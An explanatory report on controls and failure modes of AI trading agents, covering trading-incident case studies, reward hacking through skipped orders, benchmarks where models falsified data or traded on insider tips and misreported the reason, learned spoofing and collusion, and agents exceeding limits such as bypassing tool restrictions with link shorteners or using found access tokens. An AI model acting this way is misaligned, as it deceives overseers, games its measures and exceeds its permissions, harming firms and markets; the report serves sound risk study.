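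The broker's own threshold may not help much, because the broker wants to know whether the customer can pay, and a manager selling shares it already owns is a fairly safe customer. A threshold based on that risk could easily be above $196 million. The manager therefore needs its own limit, based on how much the agent should need to trade.

If this limit is too tight, it will interrupt legitimate work. After a volatile month, the agent might need to sell $30 million of stock to rebalance the portfolio, and someone would have to let it exceed the $20 million limit. RTS 6 allows temporary exceptions for specific trades in exceptional circumstances, if the risk function verifies them and a designated person authorises them. A firm that needs an exception every month has probably set the limit too low.

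Some researchers have built similar controls into trading agents. Hua and colleagues describe SAE, which applies exposure budgets and cooldown periods before it releases an order, and AgenticAITA, which blocks any output that violates its fixed rules. Fixed rules have the advantage of not depending on the language model's judgement, but Hua and colleagues caution that strict rules can also block useful outputs that don't fit the expected format.

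### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital had a limit that should have caught its error, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop an order. The firm accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. A router called SMARS took in large "parent" orders and sent smaller "child" orders to trading venues. According to the SEC, whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied, the trouble began with router code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted.

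Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router and didn't retest Power Peg. Knight later wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August 2012, and reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. Nobody noticed, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the deployment.

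From about 8 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Customer orders carrying the flag then activated the old code on the eighth server. Without a working counter, the server kept sending child orders for parent orders it had already filled. Another part of Knight's system had recorded them as filled, but this information never reached the router.

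Senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen didn't display the limits or raise alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. While they looked for the cause, the technology team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Within about 45 minutes, Knight's router had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. The firm had bought about $3.5 billion of stocks it didn't want and sold short about $3.15 billion of others, and it eventually lost more than $460 million. Its gross position was about $6.65 billion, but its net position was only about $350 million, so a limit on the net position would have missed most of the exposure.

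Knight checked orders before they reached the router, but the orders were still correct at that stage. The SEC criticised Knight for lacking adequate controls at the last point before the market, such as a comparison of the orders leaving the router with those entering it. An agent that passes its orders to an execution algorithm needs the same comparison, because the algorithm can mishandle a correct $4.9 million order.

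Knight also had no clear guidance for staff on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, so a kill switch might not have been enough. The firm paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the Market Access Rule (SEC, 2013).

### Citigroup, May 2022

On 2 May 2022, Citigroup's controls stopped most of a mistaken $444 billion order. A trader in London had wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares as a hedge. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK markets, explains how the error happened.

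The trader entered 58 million in the quantity field instead of the value field. The order system treated this as 58 million units of a share index and created a basket of 349 stocks. The trader checked the basket's value, but a data feed was down and the system had substituted −1 for the price of the index. The screen therefore showed a value of −58,000,000, the number the trader expected.

The system then displayed 711 warnings in one window, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. Some came from hard blocks, which a trader can't override. The rest came from soft blocks, and the trader overrode all of these without reading the full list. The trader then clicked "OK" on a final box that gave the value of the remaining basket as about $196 billion.

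| What happened to the basket | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks in the order system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the execution system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to execute when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The execution algorithm was spreading the sales over the rest of the day, so only a small part of the basket reached the market. Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion of shares in about 14 minutes. A broad index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

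The hard block applied to any single stock order above $2 billion, so a basket of 349 orders, each just under this limit, could have reached nearly $700 billion without triggering it. A hard block on the basket's total value would have stopped the whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, but the London desk didn't. During the market turmoil of March 2020, the bank had also loosened another control, so that selling in a stock stopped after a 15% price move instead of 5%, and it hadn't reviewed that setting since.

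The people monitoring the trades didn't stop them either. The team that normally watched the desk's orders was on leave, and the team covering for it didn't escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Some of the covering team were checking newswires to find out why the market had fallen. A third team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, according to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024). That team raised the matter by email 20 minutes after the trader had found the mistake and cancelled the order. The two regulators fined Citigroup about £61.6 million in total. The PRA also criticised the bank for testing its systems separately, without following an order through all of them.

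The same PRA notice describes a smaller incident in May 2018 that may be more relevant to agents. A client wanted Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, so that the two orders would cancel out. The exchange rejected both orders for exceeding its limit of €20 million. Staff saw only the rejected purchase, split it in two and sent it back. The first part, for 2 million shares, reached the closing auction without the matching sale and drove up the price, which cost Citigroup $2.7 million.

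Splitting an order is often a reasonable response to a size limit, and the staff weren't trying to evade a control. An agent whose order is rejected as too large may well split it too, and it might have no information about why the limit was there.

### What supervisors have found since

Supervisors in the UK and the EU have recently looked at how well firms apply these rules. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, but some had weak testing or hadn't made clear who was responsible for the controls. Compliance staff at some firms didn't know enough about the algorithms to challenge them.

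Firms that bought their algorithms relied on the vendor's simulation tests, and some didn't understand how the vendor had developed the algorithm. Most firms that deploy agents will probably be in this position, at least with the language model. According to *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA required attestations from two of the firms, which are formal assurances that a firm will make specific improvements.

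These were specialist trading firms, so their results may be weak evidence about an asset manager that is new to automated trading. ESMA and national regulators jointly examined a broader group. ESMA found that most investment firms had pre-trade controls, but that implementation and governance were "often divergent and not always robust" (Regulation Tomorrow, *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II*, 2025).

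ESMA followed this with its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), guidance that doesn't change the law. According to CMS, the briefing makes hard blocks mandatory and strongly recommends soft blocks. Deloitte's *Mind the Gaps*, a consultancy's summary, reports that ESMA also expects cumulative checks, so that firms can't avoid a limit by splitting an order. Firms would have to support their settings with data, which might have exposed Citigroup's $2 billion limit. Deloitte goes further and recommends that firms treat the controls as risk models and back-test them regularly. Deloitte sells this kind of help, but the comparison is good because a firm can check how often a limit blocks legitimate orders far more easily than it can check an agent's reasoning.

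Neither RTS 6 nor the directive behind it mentions AI, but ESMA applies their existing articles to it. A firm's annual self-assessment should therefore cover how AI affects its trading decisions, and compliance staff should have a general understanding of how the AI works. CMS notes that ESMA also wants algorithms to be explainable, which many AI tools may not be. Deloitte reports that ESMA also warns that a series of small changes can add up to a material one. This could easily happen with an agent if traders keep adjusting its instructions and nobody thinks any single edit warrants new tests.

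### What the controls miss

Trading controls are most useful against unintended action chains. A cumulative limit can stop a run of sales even if each sale was permitted and nobody knows why the agent made it. But the limit doesn't detect the chain itself, so an agent that sells $15 million of the wrong stocks and then stops won't trigger a $20 million limit.

Hard blocks also reduce the damage from over-reliance, because they work even when nobody is paying attention. Soft blocks and monitoring depend on someone reading the alerts and acting. At Citigroup, the hard blocks in the order system removed $248 billion from the basket, while the soft blocks removed nothing.

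The rules help only partly with decision provenance. RTS 6 requires a firm to know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, and to keep records of who made and approved every material change to the software. The firm could use these records to establish which version was running and that the rebalancing agent sold the stock, but not that it did so because of a false news item.

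Goal misalignment is the hardest for these controls to catch. A limit can cap the losses from an agent with the wrong goal. RTS 6 also requires automated surveillance for signs of market manipulation, which might catch an agent that has found an illegal way to make money. But an agent can pursue the wrong goal with orders of ordinary size and price, or by not trading at all. If it keeps its costs down by leaving the hard-to-sell holdings in the portfolio, a pre-trade control has no order to block.

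## How a trading agent comes to pursue the wrong goal

A trading agent can come to pursue the wrong goal in three main ways. The firm may score the agent on a measure that poorly reflects what the firm wants. The agent may break a rule to reach a sensible target. Or the agent may learn by trial and error that a harmful strategy, such as misleading other traders, makes money.

### A score that leaves out the hard orders

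Suppose the asset manager sends its rebalancing agent 100 orders of $1 million each and scores it on the average cost of the orders it fills. Cost here means how much worse the agent's price is than the market price when it received the order, in basis points (hundredths of a percent). Eighty of the orders are in heavily traded stocks and cost 2 basis points each. The other twenty are in stocks that are hard to sell, and cost 20. If the agent fills them all, the average is

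(80 × 2 + 20 × 20) ÷ 100 = 5.6 basis points

If the agent skips the twenty hard orders, its score improves to 2.0. But the manager still needs to sell those stocks. By the time someone does, the price has moved and they cost 40 basis points each, so the true average is

(80 × 2 + 20 × 40) ÷ 100 = 9.6 basis points

| What the agent does | Its score | True average cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
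| Fills all 100 orders | 5.6 | 5.6 | $56,000 |
| Skips ten of the hard orders | 4.0 | 7.6 | $76,000 |
| Skips all twenty | 2.0 | 9.6 | $96,000 |

The agent could improve its score further by also skipping the more expensive of the easy orders, because skipping any order that costs more than the current average lowers that average. The best possible score comes from filling only the cheapest order of the day.

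Validators would approve this agent if their outcomes analysis used the same measure. They might predict from a standard cost model that the orders the agent fills will cost about 2 basis points, then check the records and find that they did. Both figures are accurate, but they exclude the skipped orders, because an order that never filled has no price to compare. More data wouldn't help, since a full year of trading would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. If the validators compared this agent with one that filled every order, they would prefer this one.

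FINRA's warning about reward functions applies if developers train the agent on such a score, but a language-model agent can come to pursue the score without further training. The manager might put the score in the agent's instructions. Or staff might try ten versions of the instructions and keep the one with the lowest average cost. They would then keep a version that happens to skip hard orders, even if none of the ten mentions the score.

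AI researchers call this reward hacking. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed rewards from loopholes in the training environment, though it says the two overlap. The skipped orders result from a flaw in the reward, so the manager has to change the score. If the agent had instead learned to exploit a simulator that filled every order at the quoted price, the manager would have to fix the simulator.

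The usual fix for the score is to use implementation shortfall, which compares the proceeds of the whole order with what it would have fetched at the initial price. *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (2025) uses such a reward and makes the algorithm sell whatever is left at the deadline. *Reinforcement Learning for Execution under Dynamic Fees in a Closed-Loop DEX Simulator* (2026) applies a similar rule that ensures every order is completed, so an algorithm can't lower its cost by leaving part of an order unfilled.

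Forced completion can cause problems of its own. An algorithm might wait too long and then have to sell in a hurry. *TT-DAC-PS* (2026) discourages this by rewarding progress at every step. A penalty for unfinished orders can also make the algorithm trade too aggressively. In *JaxMARL-HFT* (2025), a learned algorithm traded far more aggressively than a baseline that spread its orders evenly over time, probably because the penalty at the end was still large. Sometimes the right decision is not to sell, for example after a false rumour has halved the price. A firm could allow for this by letting a person cancel the order, as long as the cancelled order still counts in the score.

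Scoring the agent on several measures helps only if one of them includes the cost of unfilled orders. Suppose the manager still scores the agent on the average cost of filled orders but also requires it to fill at least 90% of orders. The agent can still skip ten hard orders and score 4.0 when the true average is 7.6. The requirement halves the damage, but the agent still has an incentive to skip hard orders.

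### When a target outweighs a rule

Even a well-chosen target can conflict with a rule. The best-known test of this in finance dates from 2023 and is now mainly of historical interest. Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had GPT-4 act as a trader at a simulated firm, put it under pressure to improve its results, and sent it a merger tip it wasn't allowed to trade on. The model often traded on the tip anyway, then gave its manager a different reason for the trade. The researchers also varied conditions such as the amount of pressure, the instructions and the apparent risk of getting caught.

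*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader test of twelve models from 2025 and 2026. Each of the 40 scenarios gives an agent a role, rules to follow, a multi-step task, and a performance target that it can reach by cheating. In one, the agent has to invite at least 50 eligible patients to join a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 patients in the database qualify. The model Minimax-M2.7 labelled the other 25 patients' test results as likely data entry errors, with no evidence, and overwrote them.

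Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in 80 runs, while GPT-5.5 had them in 21.2% of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 43.8% and Grok 4.20 in 62.8%. Nine of the twelve models broke the rules in at least a quarter of their runs. Because the test had only 40 scenarios, Li and colleagues calculate that Claude Opus 4.7's result is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 9%.

The wording of the task had some effect. Each scenario had one version that required the agent to achieve a result and another that only described the result as desirable. The model broke the rules under both wordings in 109 pairs of runs, only under the stricter wording in 50, and only under the milder wording in 30. A manager therefore can't count on better behaviour from changing "finish by the close" to "try to finish by the close".

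Context mattered more. In two scenarios the agent did nearly the same job, checking whether experimental data met a statistical threshold and then writing a report. Models manipulated the data in 66.7% of runs when the report was for a journal submission, but in only 4.5% when it was for a research grant renewal. The results are therefore hard to apply to trading, because only four of the 40 scenarios concern finance and a change of setting alone can move the rate by that much.

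The benchmark has other limits. Li and colleagues deliberately built loopholes into some scenarios, so the rates don't estimate how often agents misbehave in practice. A panel of four AI models judged the runs with no human check, although the judges mostly agreed. All the agents used the same basic design.

*ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on trading itself. Each simulated trader starts with $100,000 and makes three decisions a day for ten days. The market rules vary by setting and include limits on daily price moves and a ban on selling shares on the day they were bought. On average, 8.0% of the orders from GPT-6 Astra broke a market rule, compared with 11.5% for Claude Fable and 11.8% for Kimi K3. A program blocked all of these orders.

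Pressure seems to matter too. All three models had more orders rejected when the instructions asked for maximum profit than when they asked for good returns within the rules. With an aggressive persona, 14.6% of Astra's orders failed the checks, compared with 3.2% with a conservative one. These figures include orders that failed for ordinary reasons such as a lack of cash. Luo and colleagues don't claim that the wording caused the differences, because the simulated prices also varied between conditions. Astra's rates are low partly because it submitted no orders in about 42% of sessions.

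Some of the violations look more like mistakes than like cases where the agent put its target ahead of a rule. The standard prompt left out information that the agent needed to follow certain rules, such as how many shares it had bought that day. In an earlier run, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that a stock had risen 15.4%, which is above the 10% daily limit. It then submitted a sale at that price and wrote that the order complied with every rule.

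Managers should test an agent under pressure as well as in ordinary conditions. For the rebalancing agent, the manager could run the same afternoon twice, once with a relaxed deadline and once with a message that the client will leave if the job isn't finished. In both runs, the agent should be unable to finish without breaking a rule, such as a ban on using confidential information or a cap on its share of a stock's trading. If violations rise in the second run, the manager has found a problem that ordinary testing would have missed. The manager would have to repeat the test with different roles and wordings, and again whenever the vendor updates the model, because violations can become more common from one version to the next. In Li and colleagues' scenarios, the violation rate rose from 6.3% with GPT-5.1 to 21.2% with GPT-5.5.

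Testing doesn't prevent a violation. A hard block can stop an order that breaks a price limit, but it is much harder to write a program that recognises a trade based on a confidential tip.

### Learning to spoof

Spoofing means placing orders that the trader intends to cancel before they execute, usually to give a false impression of supply or demand. It is illegal in US futures markets. Researchers have studied it with reinforcement learning since at least 2015, when Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard published *Learning Unfair Trading*. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards.

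In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) asked whether a program could learn to spoof without anyone intending it. He built a simulated stock market with about a thousand traders, ten of which predicted short-term price moves from the balance of buy and sell orders. He then added a learning agent whose reward was its trading profit, less a small charge for each request it sent to the exchange. The agent used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value in each situation and increasingly favours the action with the highest estimate.

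One version of the agent could only buy at the available price, sell, or do nothing. It made an average of $405 a day. Another version could also place orders below the market price and cancel them, both of which are normal and legal. This version learned to spoof and made about $62,000 a day. Byrd identified the spoofing with a neural network that scores the agent's last 20 actions from 0 to 1.

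He then tried two remedies. One reduces the reward when the agent's behaviour resembles spoofing:

adjusted reward = profit × (1 − detector score)

A $1,000 profit with a detector score of 0.75 therefore counts as $250. The other remedy leaves the reward unchanged and makes suspicious actions less likely when the agent selects an action.

| Version of the agent | Average daily profit | Average detector score |
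|---|---|---|
| Limited actions | $405 | 0.000 |
| All actions, no remedy | $61,764 | 0.755 |
| All actions, reduced reward | $19,987 | 0.072 |
| All actions, suspicious ones less likely | $21,871 | 0.043 |

Byrd concludes that the remedies let the agent make good profits without spoofing, but the size of those profits is suspicious. With either remedy in place, the agent earned about fifty times as much as the version that couldn't spoof, and the traders who relied on the order book lost about $85,000 a day instead of less than $2,000. The agent may have found a legitimate strategy that the limited version couldn't use, or a form of manipulation that the detector had never seen. Byrd acknowledges that the method can only discourage behaviour that the detector recognises.

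The simulation may also make spoofing easier than it is in practice, because its traders follow stylised strategies, whereas real traders might stop responding to orders that keep disappearing. Still, other simulations have produced similar results. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) reviews one in which a model learned to disguise its spoofing as ordinary market making.

Unlike these programs, most language-model agents don't learn directly from their results in the market, and they show less sign of the problem. In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) gave two Claude models ordinary trading tasks in 1,680 simulated sessions and recorded no spoofing alerts, only cases of an agent trading with itself.

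Taking away actions is the most reliable remedy in Byrd's results, but it also limits legitimate trading the most. An agent that can't cancel an order can't spoof, but it also can't withdraw an order when the market moves. A firm could instead allow cancellations and avoid training the agent on raw profit.

### Collusion without an agreement

Traders can also gain at other people's expense by trading less. Suppose two traders know that a stock is worth $1.20 more than its price, and every 1,000 shares they buy between them pushes the price up by 10 cents. If they compete, each buys 4,000 shares. The price rises by 80 cents, leaving a profit of 40 cents a share, or $1,600 each. If each buys only 3,000 shares, the price rises by 60 cents, leaving a profit of 60 cents a share, or $1,800 each.

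| Shares bought by A and B | Price rise | Profit of A | Profit of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 and 4,000 | $0.80 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| 3,000 and 3,000 | $0.60 | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| 4,500 and 3,000 | $0.75 | $2,025 | $1,350 |

Both traders earn more when they both hold back than when they compete, but each can gain in the short run by cheating. Trader A earns an extra $225 by buying 4,500 shares while B buys 3,000. If B then competes in every later round, A earns $200 less in each, so after two of those rounds A has lost more than it gained by cheating. When both traders hold back, it costs the people on the other side of the trades money and leaves the price further from what the stock is worth.

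In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found that Q-learning traders can show this restraint without communicating. They simulated a market with two informed traders, a market maker who sets the price, "noise traders" who buy and sell at random, and investors who respond to the price but know nothing about the asset's true value. The informed traders earned more than they would have by competing, for one of two different reasons depending on the market.

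When there was little random trading and many uninformed investors, the two algorithms learned to punish each other for trading heavily. If the last price was close to normal, both traded cautiously. If it had moved a lot, which usually meant that one of them had traded heavily, both traded aggressively for about two rounds. Their profits were about 10% above the competitive level. Dou and colleagues confirmed this explanation by removing the last price from the algorithms' information, which made the extra profit disappear.

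When there was a lot of random trading, the algorithms traded less aggressively because of a flaw in how they learned. A large order sometimes loses heavily through bad luck. The algorithm then lowers its estimate of large orders and stops placing them, so the estimate is never corrected. Good luck has no such lasting effect, because the algorithm keeps using the strategy and its estimate comes back down. Eventually both algorithms abandon large orders. Neither is responding to the other. When Dou and colleagues forced one to trade more aggressively, the other did not change its behavior.

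The two mechanisms need different remedies. Hiding past prices stops the punishment, but it would also cripple most trading strategies. The learning flaw is easier to fix, since Tran and Yu (2026) report in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* that it goes away if the algorithm also updates its estimates for the actions it didn't take.

Tran and Yu also tested whether traders really punish a rival for cheating. They copied a running simulation, forced one trader in the copy to cheat, and compared the other trader's behaviour in the two versions. In their main trading experiment, Q-learning traders came close to cartel behaviour, but the rival never reacted and cheating was profitable. With less random trading, the rival did react, but too weakly to make cheating unprofitable. This doesn't quite refute Dou and colleagues, who found that punishment requires uninformed investors, because Tran and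 Yu's basic market has none. It does show that high profits alone don't prove that traders are enforcing a cartel.

Experiments on selling a large holding give clearer evidence of punishment. In *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, Koulouris and Campajola (2026) trained ten pairs of agents to sell the same asset over the same ten periods. Every pair learned to sell more slowly at first than competing sellers would, which lowered both agents' costs. When the researchers forced one agent to sell more in the first period, the other sped up its sales and pushed down the price. In all 10,000 test cases, the agent that had sold early lost more from this response than it had gained by selling early.

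However, these markets had only two sellers and almost no random price movement, so each agent could easily infer what the other was doing. Koulouris and Campajola also tested only one kind of cheating, and always with the partner an agent had trained with. These limits on the tests matter because of a result from price-setting, where most research on algorithmic collusion began. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) reproduced the standard evidence of punishment in 1,024 pairs of Q-learning sellers. But the sellers reacted similarly when a rival raised its price, even though raising a price isn't cheating. The most profitable form of cheating would have raised profits by 17.5% on average. When the researchers matched sellers with new partners and switched off learning, coordination fell by 80%.

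The time needed to learn is another reason for doubt. Dou and colleagues' simulations took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle. Newer methods are faster. Frick (2026) found in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* that price-setting algorithms can reach collusion within 50,000 rounds. In 36% of his simulations, the algorithms had also learned punishments that made a single round of cheating unprofitable.

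Language models behave differently from these learners. Tran and Yu gave models a plain description of the market and let them trade without further training. GPT-5.5 traded at almost exactly the competitive level. The small model Qwen3-8B appeared very competitive in a thin market and collusive in a deep one, but only because it didn't adjust its orders to the amount of other trading. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) studied sellers built on language models, which colluded more when they could communicate directly, according to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a review of the field. The review adds that the sellers' behaviour also depended on the model and on instructions about oversight and urgency. A firm can therefore reduce the risk of collusion by not letting its agents communicate directly with other firms' agents.

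None of these studies documents collusion between trading agents in a live market. The closest real-world evidence comes from the pricing of goods. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) calls the evidence that algorithms raise prices there "now substantial". But companies' algorithms may not resemble those in the experiments. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey, finds little evidence that Q-learning is widespread in pricing, and cites work in which collusion broke down when the algorithms moved from their training environment to the market.

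### Is "goal" the right word?

Most of these results don't require the agent to have an aim in mind, though the word "goal" can suggest one. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) points out that reward hacking requires neither deception nor an intent to evade evaluation. Dou and colleagues' traders in the noisy market had stopped placing large orders without trying to collude. Brown (2025) objects on similar grounds in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, asking how there can be a secret agreement without an agreement. The US legal definition of spoofing depends on intent, so Byrd suggests that a firm whose agent learned to spoof by accident may not have broken the law.

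A language model's behaviour changes so much with context that it is difficult to say what goal it is pursuing. A model that falsifies data for a journal but not for a grant application doesn't seem to have a stable goal of meeting targets. Ignorance of the rules doesn't fully explain the violations either. When Li and colleagues later asked the eleven models that had broken rules to judge the runs in which they did so, seven rated at least 82% of those runs as unethical. These models could recognise the violations afterwards, but the result doesn't show that they had weighed them up at the time.

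A firm only needs to define an agent's goal as whatever the agent's actions reliably bring about. It can then look for the cause of a wrong goal by changing one thing at a time. If the rebalancing agent keeps leaving hard-to-sell stocks in the portfolio, the manager can rerun it with a score that counts unfilled orders. If the agent now sells them, the original score probably caused the problem. If it still doesn't, the agent may be bad at finding buyers, in which case changing its goal won't help.

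## How permitted steps add up to an unintended result

An agent with a sensible goal can still produce a result nobody wanted, because each step builds on the ones before it. Knight Capital's router produced such an unintended action chain in 2012 by repeatedly sending the same kind of order. An agent's chain can be harder to spot because its steps may all be different.

### How small error rates add up

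Suppose a rebalancing takes the agent 50 steps, counting every query, calculation and order, and the agent gets each step right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting all 50 right is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

If the agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time, the chance of a flawless job rises to about 95%. To reach 99%, the agent could make only about one mistake in 5,000 steps.

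In practice, errors are unlikely to be independent. Suppose a data feed breaks on 2% of days, half the agent's steps go wrong on those days, and it makes no mistakes on any other day. The average error rate is still 1% per step, but 98% of jobs are flawless and the other 2% have about 25 wrong steps each. A firm that measures only the average can't tell whether to expect frequent small failures or occasional severe ones.

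The calculation also leaves out recovery. If the agent catches and corrects nine out of ten errors, the effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of success rises from 61% to 95%. But the agent has to catch errors before acting on them, because it can rerun a bad query but can't undo a mistaken sale. It will also miss an error if it checks its work against the same wrong figure it used to do the work.

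Some errors don't matter, such as misreading a news story about a stock the agent wasn't going to trade. The chance of an acceptable job is therefore higher than 61%, which is the chance of a job with no errors.

### From a stale position to a margin call

The rebalancing agent starts the day with $24 million of a stock and a target of $16 million. At 11:00 it sells the $8 million excess in two orders, of $5 million and $3 million. At noon the software around the language model crashes and restarts, wiping the text that recorded the morning's trades. The new session looks up the current positions, but the position database hasn't loaded those trades yet. It still shows $24 million, so the agent sells another $8 million.

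By mid-afternoon the database has caught up and shows only $8 million of the stock, half the target. Buying the shares back before the close would be expensive. But the agent can trade index futures, contracts whose value follows the whole market. The manager added this tool so the agent could invest new client money quickly. The agent buys $8 million of futures to cover the gap until the next day. Overnight the market falls 3%, the futures lose $240,000, and the broker issues a margin call, a demand for that amount in cash.

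| Time | Step | Why it looked correct | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:00 | Sells $8 million of the stock | The holding was $8 million above target | Nothing |
| 13:00 | Reads the holding as $24 million | The database returned a normal answer | The figure was from before the sales |
| 13:05 | Sells another $8 million | The latest figure showed an $8 million excess | The holding was already on target |
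| 15:30 | Buys $8 million of index futures | The holding was now $8 million below target | The agent had created the gap itself |
| Next morning | The broker makes a margin call | The futures had lost $240,000 | Nobody had planned to hold futures |

The order limits don't stop any of this. Each sale is within the $5 million cap, and the four sales add up to $16 million, below a daily limit of $20 million. The futures don't count towards that limit if the manager applied it only to share sales. A trader who reviewed the 13:05 sale would probably approve it too, unless she remembered the sale at 11:00.

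The $240,000 overstates the cost of the mistake if the stock also fell, because the manager would have lost money on the missing shares anyway. But the hedge is imperfect. If the stock rises 2% while the market falls 3%, the manager loses $240,000 on the futures and misses a $160,000 gain on the shares, so the mistake costs $400,000 before trading costs.

### How chains start

A stale or false fact is dangerous because the agent may have no reason to recheck it. In February 2026, a cryptocurrency agent called Lobstar Wilde gave away its entire holding of one token after losing track of what it owned. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, had given the agent a wallet with $50,000 and the goal of turning it into $1 million, according to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*. Strangers then created a token named after Lobstar Wilde and sent the agent 5% of the supply. The agent began regularly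 buying small amounts of the token and giving them to people who asked for help.

According to Pash, the accident began with a crash caused by a tool name that was too long. The crash stopped the system from saving its recent memory. After the restart, the agent still had its personality files and long-term notes, but no record of the tokens it already owned. When a user asked for money for a sick uncle, the agent bought about $300 worth of tokens and checked its balance. It saw 52 million tokens, treated them all as the new purchase, and sent them to the user.

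The tokens were worth about $441,000 on paper, although the recipient reportedly got only about $40,000 for them. Infobae's *Intentó hacer una broma a un agente IA* (2026) put their value lower, at nearly €200,000, and noted that the agent had no transfer limits or staged approvals. The transfer was irreversible. This was one person's experiment, and the explanation of the cause is their own, but the sequence closely resembles the one with the stale position in the rebalancing example.

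A chain can also start with a retry. Suppose the agent sends an order to sell $5 million of stock and the confirmation gets lost. The agent can't tell from the missing confirmation whether the order arrived. If it sends the order again, it may sell $10 million. If a firm sends 100 orders a day and loses one confirmation in 200, an agent that always retries would duplicate an order about every two days.

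An agent can cause trouble by using a tool for a purpose the firm didn't intend, as with the futures. Permissions usually control which tools an agent can use, and much less often what it uses them for. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes similar problems outside finance, including cases where the company's Claude models submitted sensitive forms on real websites. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but didn't mention submitting forms, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

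In another case, Haiku 4.5 had clear instructions to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected one more confirmation page. A trading agent could make the same mistake with an order screen.

Agents also work around restrictions. Several Claude models used link-shortening services to get around a length limit in their web-fetching tool. Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic had set this limit on some of its tools partly to prevent attacks. In two other cases, Claude Mythos 5 used access tokens it had found on public websites to reach data that normally required a fee. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact, and considers them much less severe than the security incidents it reported in July and September.

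It isn't always obvious what counts as a workaround. The rebalancing agent splits its $8 million sale in two because of the $5 million cap. This is what the manager wanted if the cap was meant to stop large orders from moving the price, but it defeats the cap if the purpose was to make a person look at large trades. Like the Citigroup staff who split a rejected order in 2018, the agent may not know what the limit is for.

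When several agents work together, one agent can treat another's guess as fact. TradingAgents, a research system modelled on a trading firm, has twelve agents. Four analysts gather information, researchers argue for and against a trade, and other agents assess the risk and make the decision. *POIROT* (2026), a study of how to trace faults in such systems, found that two of the analysts reported values for market indicators without calling the tools that retrieve the data. The company accounts also included quarters after the simulation date. The researcher agents can debate at length without finding either problem, because both sides start from the same reports.

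### Disturbing one part at a time

In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) disturbed one part of a trading agent at a time to measure how far a fault can spread. The agents started with $5,000 and traded about 100 large US stocks in technology and other sectors, using real prices from one October. One kind of agent chose its own tools and steps, while the other followed a fixed sequence of analysis, decision and execution.

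| What the researchers changed | Flexible agent's return: normal → disturbed | Fixed-sequence agent's return: normal → disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Invented news | 11.6% → 5.3% | No matching normal run → 5.8% |
| Reversed cues in the instructions | 7.8% → 0.9% | 0.9% → 0.6% |
| False records of past trades | 7.8% → 1.9% | 1.0% → −0.2% |
| False readings of current positions | 7.8% → 9.8% | 0.9% → −61.0% |

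The largest loss came from a false position reading. The software kept showing that the fixed-sequence agent owned a stock, so the agent kept selling. Once the real shares were gone, each sale added to a short position, a bet that the price would fall, but the market rose. The agent's exposure averaged 647% of its capital, compared with 21% in the normal run. A simple limit on total positions would have stopped this early, even if nobody knew the reading was false.

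The flexible agent had the opposite fault. Its software always reported that the agent owned none of a particular stock, so the agent kept buying. Because the price rose, it made more money than it did with correct information. Its largest holding reached 63% of the portfolio, compared with 39% normally. Anyone monitoring only its profits would have concluded that it was doing well.

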